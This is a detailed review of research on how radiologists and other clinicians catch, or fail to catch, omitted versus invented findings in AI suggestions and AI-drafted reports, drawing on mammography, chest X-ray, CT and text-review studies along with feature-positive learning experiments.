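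Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions were meant to establish its credibility.

Nobody in this experiment graded the mammograms unaided, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions added. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to grade. But another mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found that radiologists' errors matched the AI's in size and direction, and that they followed suggestions that were too low as well as ones that were too high. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right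 and wrong 72% of the time when it was wrong.

Language models can give an argument for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that the readers chose from a list of diagnoses, first unaided and then with one of two models.

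GPT-5 worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers accepted 40% of wrong suggestions with weaker explanations, this odds ratio means they would accept about 53% with better ones.

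In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, another kind of tumour, and gave a persuasive explanation. Four of five readers accepted its diagnosis. The explanation may not be the whole reason, because a wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is both easier to argue for and harder to reject. The readers could see the tumour and only had to name it, so the study does not test whether they would notice something the model had left out.

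### How easily can a reader check the advice?

The mammography software outlined a specific region, so readers could look there and decide. In two of the three AI sessions with chest X-rays, radiologists saw only the word "Abnormal". To reject that label, they had to make sure both lungs were clear, which takes the same kind of open-ended search as finding an omission.

Showing the location did not solve the problem, though. In the last session, a box outlined the suspicious region, and radiologists still recommended an unnecessary CT for 80.5% of the falsely marked patients, compared with 86% without the box (p = 0.19). Even when radiologists know where to look, a single frontal X-ray may not be enough to tell whether a faint shadow is a tumour or overlapping tissue. A CT would settle it, and requesting one in an experiment has no real consequences.

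Radiologists also recommended slightly more unnecessary CTs when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file (86%) than when they believed it would delete it (80.5%; p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded result feels legally safer. A reader may therefore check a false positive, doubt it, and still accept it.

The boxes may have reduced omissions. Radiologists missed 21% of the wrongly labelled cancers in the session with boxes, compared with 33% in the matching session without them (p = 0.04). These cancers had no box, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, which radiologists could then put into the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times.

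### Does expertise protect against both errors?

Experience seems to help readers reject false positives. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the two more experienced groups to follow suggestions that were too high. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI raised inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Moderately experienced readers showed no such trade-off.

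Greater expertise also made Song's readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), but expertise does not fully protect readers. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* quotes Dratsch as surprised that even highly experienced radiologists did worse when the advice was wrong. In a 2026 simulation described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heatmaps reduced biased decisions among junior readers from 41.7% to 20%, but senior readers still made biased decisions in about one in six manipulated cases.

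Expertise may protect less against omissions than against false marks. Experts can use their knowledge of normal anatomy to reject a false mark, but that knowledge doesn't help with a region they never examine. The Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Because all of them were experienced mammography readers, the study cannot show whether novices would have missed even more.

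### How often is the software right?

The value of a mark depends on how many marks are false. Alberdi and colleagues cite an evaluation in which their CAD system marked about 90% of cancers but also most normal cases. If it marks 70% of normal cases and 0.6% of screened women have cancer, a woman whose mammogram is marked has a 0.8% chance of cancer, hardly more than before. The chance falls to 0.2%, a third of the original risk, if her mammogram has no marks.

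Readers can reasonably give little weight to a mark from software like this and more weight to the absence of one. Readers who do so will reject most false marks but miss some of the cancers that the software missed, as happened in the CAD study.

The other systems gave people more reason to follow positive advice. The flight aid was right in 88 of its 94 recommendations, and the label "Abnormal" was right on 41 of 49 chest X-rays. The radiologists in Bernstein's study were also told beforehand that the software was accurate. People followed false advice more often in these experiments, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

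More accurate software could therefore make each remaining error harder to catch, even though there are fewer errors overall. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists used to an AI performing well may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes its performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

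If nearly every statement in a drafted report is correct, radiologists have good reason to trust both what it lists and what it leaves out. They may then accept invented findings more readily than mammography readers accept false CAD marks.

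## Are missing statements harder to catch than false ones when people review a text?

The few studies of clinicians who review text have not found a clear difference between how readily they notice false statements and missing ones. Psychologists have known since the 1960s, however, that animals and people find it harder to learn from the absence of something than from its presence. If people also generally notice false statements more readily than missing ones, radiologists should do the same when they review a draft, regardless of how software affects their search of the image.

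### Learning from an absence

The feature-positive effect is the tendency to learn more easily from a feature that is present than from one that is absent. *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature* (Looney and Griffin, 1978) describes how Jenkins and Sainsbury demonstrated it in pigeons. A key lit up on every trial, and a black dot also appeared on half of them. The dot signalled food for one group of birds, while the other group got food only when the dot was missing. The first group learned the difference much better, although the dot was equally informative for both.

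Hearst and Jenkins proposed that birds peck at whatever best predicts food. In the first group, food follows the dot every time but follows the lit key only half the time, so the birds peck at the dot and come to ignore a key without one. In the second group, food never follows the dot, so the lit key is the best predictor left, and the birds peck it whether or not the dot is there.

Looney and Griffin used a tone instead of a dot, with 20 pigeons in four groups. When the tone came just before the light, birds for which it signalled food took an average of 4.8 daily sessions to learn to peck about twice as often on food trials as on the others, while birds for which it signalled no food took 8.6. This advantage disappeared when the tone and light came on together. Birds for which the tone meant no food then learned in 7.6 sessions, while those for which it meant food hardly pecked the key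 at all. A bird looking at the key could not avoid hearing the tone, which may be why its absence became easier to use as a signal for food.

Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported the feature-positive effect in adult humans in 1980, and other researchers have repeated the finding. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986), adults sorted cards by whether one side had matching letters. They needed significantly fewer trials when they had to look for a match than when they had to look for its absence. A classroom demonstration in Tufts University's *CONCEPTS* produces a larger difference. Students choose between pairs of numbers and learn immediately whether they were right. Most work out a rule based on a present feature within 10 trials, but almost nobody works out a rule based on an absent feature within 20.

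*Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns* reports a version more like proofreading. Four pigeons had to peck at patterns with a colour flaw, and four at patterns without one. The first group learned faster (p = 0.029). With groups this small, that p-value means every bird in the first group learned sooner than every bird in the second. When the flaw was in the orientation of part of the pattern, no bird in either group had learned the task after 165 sessions. The kind of flaw mattered more than whether the birds had to peck at the patterns with the flaw or the ones without it.

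All these experiments measure how quickly a learner works out a rule. Radiologists already know that a report should mention a pneumothorax, so the feature-positive effect cannot predict how many omissions they will catch.

### Noticing additions and deletions

Other experiments are closer to reviewing, because people know what to look for and only have to notice a change. In one, adults saw two versions of a dinner place setting, one with 15 items and the other with 9, and tried to identify the six items that differed. They found significantly more of the six when the items were added than when they were removed. With pairs of pictures, adults also noticed additions more often and faster than deletions.

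Whether a missing finding counts as an addition or a deletion may depend on whether the radiologist reads the draft or looks at the image first. If the draft omits a pneumothorax that is present on the image, a radiologist who reads the draft first would see the pneumothorax as an addition. An invented finding would be a deletion, so the missing finding should be easier to notice. The prediction is the opposite if the radiologist looks at the image first.

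The comparison with a dinner table also holds only if the reader can see all the items. A radiologist who has not recognised a pneumothorax cannot notice that the draft omits it.

### Three ways to discover an omission

How hard it is to catch an omission depends on what the reader can compare the text with:

1. **The text itself.** The findings section of a report describes a lung nodule, but the impression says "Normal study". The reader can spot the problem from the report alone.
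2. **A source text.** A note about a consultation leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned. The reader has to go through the transcript and check whether each important statement is in the note.
3. **An image.** A draft leaves out a pneumothorax that no other document mentions. The reader has to find it on the X-ray.

Clinical notes often contain clues to what they omit, because the same fact can appear in several places. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, deleted facts from consultation notes to create test cases. Of 1,791 facts in the complete notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. Attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed 44% of the time, mostly because some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

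A draft written from an X-ray is unlikely to contain such clues. If the software never detected the pneumothorax, the impression will omit it too. The best hint may come from outside the draft, such as the referring doctor's question about whether the patient had a pneumothorax.

### Omissions a proofreader can spot

Researchers have tested how well radiologists catch errors by planting them in finished reports. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes an early experiment by Gertz and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne. The team collected 200 radiology reports and planted 150 errors in 100 of them. The errors fell into five categories: omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and other errors. Two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average, while two attending radiologists and two residents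 caught 80%. These rates combine all five categories, so they don't show whether omissions were harder to catch than insertions.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, used the same five categories and reported results for each. Twelve radiologists proofread 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained errors. Adding up the catches of the four radiologists at each level gives these rates:

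| Type of error | Number planted | Senior radiologists | Attending radiologists | Residents | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 12 | 75% | 67% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Insertion | 8 | 88% | 59% | 41% | 62.5% |
| Spelling | 14 | 77% | 64% | 54% | 64.9% |
| Left–right confusion | 18 | 88% | 75% | 57% | 73.1% |
| Other | 12 | 77% | 65% | 23% | 54.9% |

Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions. (For the resident with the 42% rate in the detailed results, the abstract gives 25%, which would lower the overall rate by only about one point.) As a group, they caught omissions and insertions almost equally often. Senior radiologists did better on insertions, while the others did slightly better on omissions. Experience made a much bigger difference than the type of error.

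The near-tie is weak evidence because the study used the same eight insertions and 12 omissions for everyone. Replacing one insertion that nobody noticed with one that everybody noticed would raise the detection rate for insertions by 12.5 percentage points. The choice of errors could therefore hide a moderate gap in either direction.

Shen and colleagues' categories also do not match the distinction between missing and invented findings. They count "fracture" in place of "no fracture" as an omission because a word is missing, but for a radiologist comparing the report with the image, it is an invented finding. In another of their examples of an omission, the findings describe thickened sinus linings and the impression reads "Normal study". That is closer to a false normal statement, and the sentence that contradicts it is a few lines away.

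Left–right confusions were the easiest to catch. In Shen and colleagues' example, the findings describe a bone fragment beside the left little finger, but the impression places it on the right. A careful reader can notice such a contradiction without knowing anything about the patient. An omission from an AI draft may not contradict anything in the text.

### Omissions from a summary

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave three clinicians AI-written summaries along with the source text, and asked them to highlight important content that each summary had left out and then edit the summary. Some of the summaries were consultation notes, and the others condensed hospital records. Although the clinicians had been told to look for omissions, they found an average of only 50.4% of them in 38 reviews done without error-detecting software, and took 11.4 minutes per review.

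GPT-5, a language model, had labelled the omissions, so some of the "missed" ones may be content that the clinicians considered unimportant. In a separate check, two other clinicians labelled a sample of documents sentence by sentence, and Bedi and colleagues compared their omissions with the model's. Agreement, measured by F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both extra and missing labels), was 0.80 for the hospital records and 0.66 for the consultations. If a clinician and the model label the same number of omissions, F1 equals the share of the model's list that the clinician also has. Even a clinician who considered every sentence might therefore match only about 66% to 80% of the list. Roughly, then, disagreement accounts for 20 to 34 of the 50 percentage points that reviewers missed, and incomplete checking accounts for the rest.

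The number of omissions also makes this task different from reviewing a chest X-ray draft. The average consultation had 52 sentences, and the summary omitted about six that the model classified as important. The average hospital record had 115 sentences, and the summary omitted about 56 such sentences. A reviewer who highlighted 28 of those may have stopped after deciding that the summary needed rewriting, which would be a different kind of failure from overlooking the only omission in a draft.

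The 50.4% reported by Bedi and colleagues shows that people miss many omissions when they compare two texts. The study does not report a comparable human catch rate for invented content, so it cannot show whether people would have caught more false statements.

### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch factual errors and omissions in replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the physicians had corrected the problem before they "sent" the reply.

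For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately, according to epocrates. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

In Biro's study, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, according to a review by Fox and colleagues. Fox and colleagues had found that language models checking clinical notes catch omissions less often than factual errors, a weakness they call "omission blindness". They take Biro's result as a sign that people do not share this weakness, though they describe the comparison as only indicative.

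Four faulty drafts are too few to show whether omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. Unless some drafts contained both kinds of error, the rate for at least one kind is based on two drafts at most. Suppose physicians catch 40% of factual errors and only 20% of omissions on average, but some errors of each kind are easier to notice than others. Researchers who happened to pick an easier omission and a harder factual error, each caught by 30% of physicians, would find no difference. Recruiting more physicians would not solve this problem, because they would all be judging the same drafts.

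The catch rate for each draft is also uncertain. If 6 of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 52%. Biro's result makes a very large gap between omissions and factual errors less likely, but the gap could still be big enough to matter to patients.

Reviewers may also notice an error and leave it uncorrected. For example, a physician may see that a reply leaves something out but decide that it is good enough, or plan to raise the matter at the next appointment.

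### What carries over to a radiology draft

These results apply most directly to software that writes the impression from findings a radiologist has already dictated, because the radiologist can compare one short text with another. Bedi and colleagues also tested their error-detecting software on chest X-ray reports of this kind, though not with clinicians as reviewers. The findings averaged about eight sentences, and the AI-written impression left out fewer than one important sentence per report. Checking eight sentences takes far less effort than checking 115, so radiologists should catch more than half of these omissions if they make the comparison at all.

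The effort needed to check for false statements and for omissions is more similar in text than in a radiology draft written from an image. A reviewer may have to read a whole transcript to establish that a note invented an allergy, since the patient could have mentioned it anywhere, and has to do the same to establish that the note left one out. On an X-ray, the reviewer can check an invented finding by looking at one region, but a missing finding could be anywhere. People could therefore be equally good at catching both kinds of error in text and still catch fewer missing findings in radiology drafts.

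The facts in the source text are also written out, so someone who reads a whole transcript will at least have read about the omitted allergy. A radiologist, by contrast, can look directly at a faint pneumothorax without recognising it.

Biro's experiment is more useful for understanding how people treat drafts than for comparing two kinds of error. In the proofreading experiments, radiologists whose only task was to find errors caught most of the planted ones, whereas Biro's physicians, who were answering patients, caught about a third. The errors also differed, so the change of task may explain only part of the difference. A radiologist who edits and signs a draft during a normal shift is in much the same position as those physicians, so the high catch rates from proofreading experiments probably overstate how often that radiologist would catch either missing or invented findings.

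The mix of errors left in the signed text also depends on how many of each kind the draft contained. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Suppose a set of drafts contains 70 omissions and 30 false statements, and reviewers catch 60% of each. The signed versions will contain 28 omissions and 12 false statements, although the reviewers were equally good at catching both. To find out whether reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements, researchers have to count the errors in both the drafts and the signed versions.

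## What have studies of drafted radiology reports shown about missing and invented findings?

Reports that radiologists write from AI drafts are mostly about as accurate as those they write without drafts, and in some studies more accurate. But most of these studies measure overall accuracy, not how many of a draft's missing and invented findings the radiologist corrected. A draft could make radiologists miss more of the findings it omits without lowering their overall accuracy, if it helped them enough with the rest of the report.

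### An AI-filled form for chest X-rays

Khoobi and colleagues published separate counts of missed and false findings. Eight readers at University Hospital Aachen reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. Four were novices, including two medical students, and four were residents with an average of three and a half years' experience. They first wrote free text, then used an empty structured form, and finally used the same form filled in by AI. The study treated the majority vote of six expert radiologists as the correct answer.

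The main measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if readers agree with the experts only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. Average kappa was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the empty form and 0.71 with the AI-filled form. The AI alone scored 0.81, so on average the readers would have agreed with the experts more if they had left its suggestions unchanged.

Kappa combines both kinds of error, but the supplementary results separate them:

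| Result | Free text | Empty form | AI-filled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all readers | 84% | 87% | 90% |
| Specificity, all readers | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Missed findings, novices | 78 | 37 | 36 |
| Missed findings, residents with more experience | 59 | 70 | 53 |
| False findings, novices | 196 | 291 | 161 |
| False findings, residents with more experience | 175 | 160 | 150 |

With the AI-filled form, readers missed 17% fewer findings and reported 31% fewer false ones than with the empty form. These totals combine lines that the AI filled in correctly with lines that it got wrong, so they don't measure how often readers caught the AI's errors. Its correct suggestions probably prevented many errors of both kinds, but readers may still have missed more of the findings that the AI had wrongly set to "none" than they would have with the empty form.

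Every line of the "empty" form started at "none" or "normal", so it was in effect an all-normal draft. Even so, novices missed half as many findings with it as in free text, perhaps because each line reminded them to check for something. They also reported 50% more false findings. Their kappa was 0.54 with both formats, so reporting only kappa would have hidden a large change in the kind of errors they made. The more experienced residents' errors changed less, and in the opposite direction.

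Everyone used the AI-filled form last, on X-rays they had already read twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Khoobi and colleagues think this is unlikely because accuracy did not change between the first two sessions. But the novices' errors did change between those sessions, and effects of the form could have cancelled out a practice effect, leaving kappa unchanged.

The researchers had also told the readers that the AI was a work in progress and could make mistakes, and six of the eight readers said afterwards that they did not trust it. Radiologists who use an approved product every day may rely on it more.

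Eye tracking showed a different risk, which was that readers concentrated on the central and lower parts of the lungs, where the listed findings appear. They paid less attention to the lung apices (the tops of the lungs) and to structures outside the heart and lungs. This happened with and without AI, so the likely cause is the form's list of findings rather than the AI's entries.

No gaze measure differed significantly between the two versions. Novices looked at the X-ray for an average of 8.8 seconds with the AI-filled form instead of 16.5, but with only four novices the study could easily have failed to confirm a real difference. It also could not measure how many findings readers missed by neglecting the apices, because the form had no place to report unlisted findings such as a pneumothorax or a broken rib. The version the hospital uses for patients covers such findings on further screens.

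### Errors planted in chest CT drafts

In an early pilot, Acosta and colleagues had one board-certified radiologist and two residents each report 20 chest CTs, half from an AI draft and half from an all-normal template. The researchers used GPT-4 to make the drafts from the original radiologists' reports and to insert one to three errors, such as false positives and false negatives, in half of the cases.

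Another radiologist checked the signed reports and counted an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template, or about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. The difference was not statistically significant. The team did not publish separate counts of missing and invented findings, and there were too few errors to compare the two anyway.

About 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so there were between 15 and 45 planted errors in total. Only about eight significant errors of any origin remained after signing. The readers must have corrected many of the planted errors, unless the checker judged many of them insignificant. Without a breakdown by type, we can't tell whether the eight were mostly omissions, mostly inventions or an even mix.

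The pilot's control condition was an all-normal template, which is itself a draft that omits every abnormality. The experiment therefore compared drafts that omitted a few findings with drafts that omitted all of them. This is a reasonable test of whether AI drafts are better than current practice, but it does not show how a draft changes a radiologist's search compared with a blank page.

If the readers did correct more inventions than omissions, the reporting screen could have been the reason, because it highlighted only text about abnormalities.

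### Drafts in everyday practice

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI-drafted reports in clinical use at 12 hospitals in the Northwestern University system. They compared 11,980 X-rays reported from drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using drafts. Reporting was about 15% faster with drafts.

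One measure of quality was the number of signed reports that radiologists later corrected with an addendum, which was 16 without drafts and 17 with them. But somebody has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and a missed finding may go unnoticed for months or forever. The counts are also too small to reliably show a moderate increase in misses. Even if all 16 addenda corrected missed findings, an increase of a quarter in such misses would raise the expected number only to 20, and a count of this size typically varies by about four through chance.

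The team also asked radiologists to review 800 of the reports, half of them written from drafts, without telling them which were which. Clinical accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.41). In a secondary analysis, the team divided the errors into omissions, extraneous content and problems of context, and found no difference for any type.

This is the most direct evidence from routine practice, and it makes a very large increase in omissions unlikely, but a moderate increase could have gone undetected. If reviewers found an omission in 8% of reports written without a draft, as in the MAIRA-X evaluation, a study with 400 reports per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate with drafts were about 14% or higher.

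Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Huang's reviewers agreed unanimously on the accuracy scores of only 61% of the reports. In one example from the MAIRA-X evaluation, three radiologists checked a report of a left pneumothorax. Only one recorded an omission, adding that the edge of the heart looked slightly flattened, a possible sign of a dangerous build-up of pressure.

A peer reviewer who reads the signed report before looking at the images also has much the same task as a radiologist checking a draft. Peer review may therefore undercount missing findings, which would make it harder to detect a real difference between reports written with and without drafts.

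Huang and colleagues separately tested whether the drafts could identify patients with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. Among 97,651 X-rays, the signed reports contained 33 such cases, and the system flagged 24. In eight of the other nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. The false normal statements therefore occurred mostly where the abnormality was hard to see, which is also where a radiologist would be most likely to believe the draft.

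This test could not detect that kind of mistake because it used the signed report to determine which patients had a pneumothorax. If a patient had a pneumothorax but the draft stated there was none, and the radiologist missed it too, the case counted as a correct negative. Of the 78 X-rays the system flagged, 22 had no pneumothorax according to the signed reports.

In a much larger peer review that appeared at the end of November 2026, subspecialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had started from a draft by First Read, Aidoc's drafting tool (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Radiologists made significantly fewer major diagnostic errors with drafts (Yesil, *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, 2026). Aidoc itself released the findings, but the study's size and blinding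 make it good evidence that drafts can reduce serious errors overall. Radiologists could still miss more of the findings that a draft omits, even if they make fewer errors in total.

### Sensitivity, acceptance and agreement

Eun Kyoung Hong's group at Mass General Brigham in Boston had five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays in two sessions, one with drafts and one without. According to MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*, experts rated each report's quality and how far they agreed with it. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that drafts improved sensitivity for several findings. For a widened mediastinum (the part of the chest between the lungs), it rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author worked for the company that had developed the software.

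Sensitivity counts missed findings, but overall sensitivity could rise even if radiologists found fewer of the findings that the drafts omitted. Radiologists who kept 84 of 85 widened mediastinums that the drafts mentioned, and found only seven of 15 that the drafts omitted, would reach 91% sensitivity. Without drafts, they would find 12 or 13 of those 15 if all the widened mediastinums were equally easy to see. To detect such a loss, researchers have to calculate sensitivity separately for the omitted findings.

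Hong's group also measured how often five radiologists accepted drafts unchanged when using Kakao Brain's KARA-CXR software on 756 chest X-rays. *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, in Radiology Business, reports that acceptance rose from 54.6% to 60.2% by the end of the experiment. Acceptance was higher for normal X-rays (68.9%) than for abnormal ones (52.6%).

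The acceptance rate is a poor guide to missing findings because a radiologist who overlooks an omission signs the draft unchanged, just as they would a perfect one. The rise of nearly six percentage points in acceptance could mean that the radiologists stopped making needless changes to wording, or that they checked less carefully. Hong and colleagues attribute it to growing confidence in the drafts and recommend research into how such confidence affects diagnosis.

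*First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, by Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, found a large benefit from AI drafts. Seven radiologists each read 50 scans, switching between AI drafts and unaided reporting every five cases. They were randomly assigned to start with or without drafts, so practice is less likely to explain the benefit than in the Aachen study. Four members of the team, including a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, had also worked on Acosta's pilot.

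Every scan showed at least one of 16 acute conditions. For each condition, the team compared a radiologist's report with the consensus of the other radiologists' reports. When the consensus was that a condition was present, radiologists reported it 86% of the time with drafts and 63% without. When the consensus was that it was absent, they agreed 98% of the time with drafts and 97% without.

That method can hide an omission that most radiologists make. If the draft leaves out a small abscess and most of the other radiologists miss it, the consensus becomes "no abscess". A radiologist who also misses it is then scored as agreeing, while one who finds it appears to have reported a false finding. Radiologists using the same draft are also likely to agree with one another whether or not the draft is right, and roughly half of the reports behind each consensus came from draft users. Some of the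 improvement from 63% to 86% may therefore come from their having started with the same draft.

AI tools that mark findings without writing a report can lead radiologists to accept more false findings. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists read the X-rays of 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial tools. None consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and lung nodules, some radiologists became less accurate with some tools because they reported more false positives. Radiologists may therefore not easily reject invented findings in a draft.

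### How often do drafts omit and invent findings?

According to the 2026 review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, evaluators in one large study found missed findings in 18.5% of assessments of AI-written chest X-ray reports and false findings in 11.3%. For radiologists' own reports, the figures were 17.8% and 9.7%. Several evaluators rated the same reports, so these are shares of ratings, not of patients. (The count printed beside the 11.3% would actually give 17.8%, apparently a copying error.)

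In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison of 13 models that write CT reports, 10 that write chest X-ray reports, and a fixed all-normal template. Their software uses a language model to split an AI report and a radiologist's report of the same examination into individual findings, then pairs the findings that match and classifies the differences. For each of four test sets, the table gives the average number of clinically significant errors per report for the template and for the model with the fewest errors.

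| Test set | Best model: missed | Best model: unsupported | Template: missed | Template: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, mostly normal (IU-Xray) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Chest X-rays, hospital patients (MIMIC-CXR) | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.48 | 0.05 |
| Chest CT (CT-RATE) | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.85 | 0.26 |
| Abdominal CT (Merlin-CT) | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.34 | 0.00 |

"Missed" here includes significant findings that the AI report contradicted or seriously misdescribed, and "unsupported" includes some findings that the report misstated. Missed findings outnumbered unsupported ones for nearly every model on nearly every test set. The best models missed far fewer findings than the template, but added some that the radiologist had not reported.

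Some of those additions are real abnormalities. RadMatch treats the radiologist's report as correct, so it counts an abnormality that the AI found and the radiologist missed as unsupported. It does not count an abnormality that both missed at all. Relative to inventions, both biases make omissions look rarer than they are, which strengthens the finding that omissions are more common.

Some invented findings should be easy to catch. Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, reported that the uterus had been surgically removed in 86% of scans where the radiologist had described a prostate. Others are much more plausible. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of chest CTs where the radiologist had reported it, and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. Small areas of atelectasis are common, and a radiologist can easily imagine one in a faint shadow. A study that planted only obviously absurd findings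 would greatly overestimate how many invented findings radiologists catch.

Evaluations of drafting software sometimes give invented findings more attention than missed ones. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, had three thoracic radiologists rate reports from five models on four criteria. Hallucination had its own criterion, but omissions could affect only the broader ratings of diagnostic agreement and clinical acceptability.

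### Do invented findings matter less?

A draft error also matters more if it would change the patient's treatment. Corbière and colleagues tested how well RadMatch's counts match radiologists' judgment. They had Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, rewrite 100 chest and abdominal CT reports three times each, introducing up to seven errors in each version. They intended every error to be clinically significant. Two radiologists then compared each version with the original report without knowing which errors it contained.

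The radiologists recorded 1,582 errors. They classified 57% as hallucinations and 9% as omissions, and they judged 71% of the hallucinations to be clinically insignificant. An invented finding can be harmless if, for example, it is a tiny cyst that would need no follow-up.

The radiologists judged 71% of hallucinations to be insignificant, the same share as for all recorded errors, so hallucinations were on average as important as other errors. The 9% figure for omissions depends on how many omissions the model's drafts contained, so it doesn't measure the share that radiologists caught.

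Pairs of radiologists agreed less about omissions than about hallucinations, even though they had a written original to compare against. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two people rank items, was 0.66 for the number of omissions and 0.82 for the number of hallucinations. The estimate for omissions is less certain, because the reports differed in their number of omissions in only 33 of the 100 sets. If the gap is real, studies need more reviewers to measure omissions as precisely as hallucinations.

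Radiologists also disagreed about which errors were significant. Tau was 0.40 for significant errors, compared with 0.69 for all errors. The results of a study that counts only significant errors, as Acosta's did, therefore depend heavily on who counts them.

### From the draft to the signed report

If a set of drafts contained 60 missing findings and 60 invented ones, and radiologists caught 50% of the missing findings and 80% of the invented ones, the signed reports would still contain 30 missing findings and 12 invented ones. These catch rates are hypothetical, because nobody has measured them for drafted radiology reports. Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in Biro's experiment with replies to patients caught omissions and factual errors about equally often.

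If there are 180 invented findings instead of 60, radiologists who catch 80% will leave 36 in the signed reports. Invented findings will then outnumber missing ones, even though radiologists are better at catching inventions. With these catch rates, this happens whenever the drafts contain more than 2.5 inventions for every omission. Most of the models in the RadMatch comparison omitted more findings than they invented, so missing findings would probably outnumber invented ones in the signed reports.

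The draft is not responsible for all 30 missing findings. Suppose radiologists who read the same images without a draft miss 25% of those 60 abnormalities. They would then have missed 15 anyway, and the draft accounts for only the other 15. In general, if drafts omit M findings, radiologists add a share c of them, and unaided radiologists would miss a share u, the number of extra misses is

M(1 − c − u)

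In this example, the result is 60 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.25), or 15. The count of invented findings needs the same correction. If unaided radiologists would have reported three of the 60 invented findings, the draft accounts for nine of the 12 that remain. Yan Chen's mammography experiment in Nottingham had an unaided baseline for both kinds of error, but the studies of drafted reports generally do not.

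The drafts may still be worth using despite the 15 extra misses if they list more than 15 other abnormalities that radiologists would have missed on their own. But a hospital that knows only the overall result cannot tell whether it could have had the benefit without the extra misses.

Catch rates also affect which drafts are worth using. Corbière and colleagues tested 41 combinations of model and CT test set. If omitted and invented findings count equally, only two combinations beat the all-normal template by a statistically significant margin. But if radiologists catch 50% of omissions and 80% of inventions, half of the omissions and a fifth of the inventions remain in the signed report, so an invention in the draft should count 0.4 times as much as an omission. Seven combinations beat the template when inventions had a weight of 0.5, and 13 did at 0.25, so the number at 0.4 would be between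 7 and 13.

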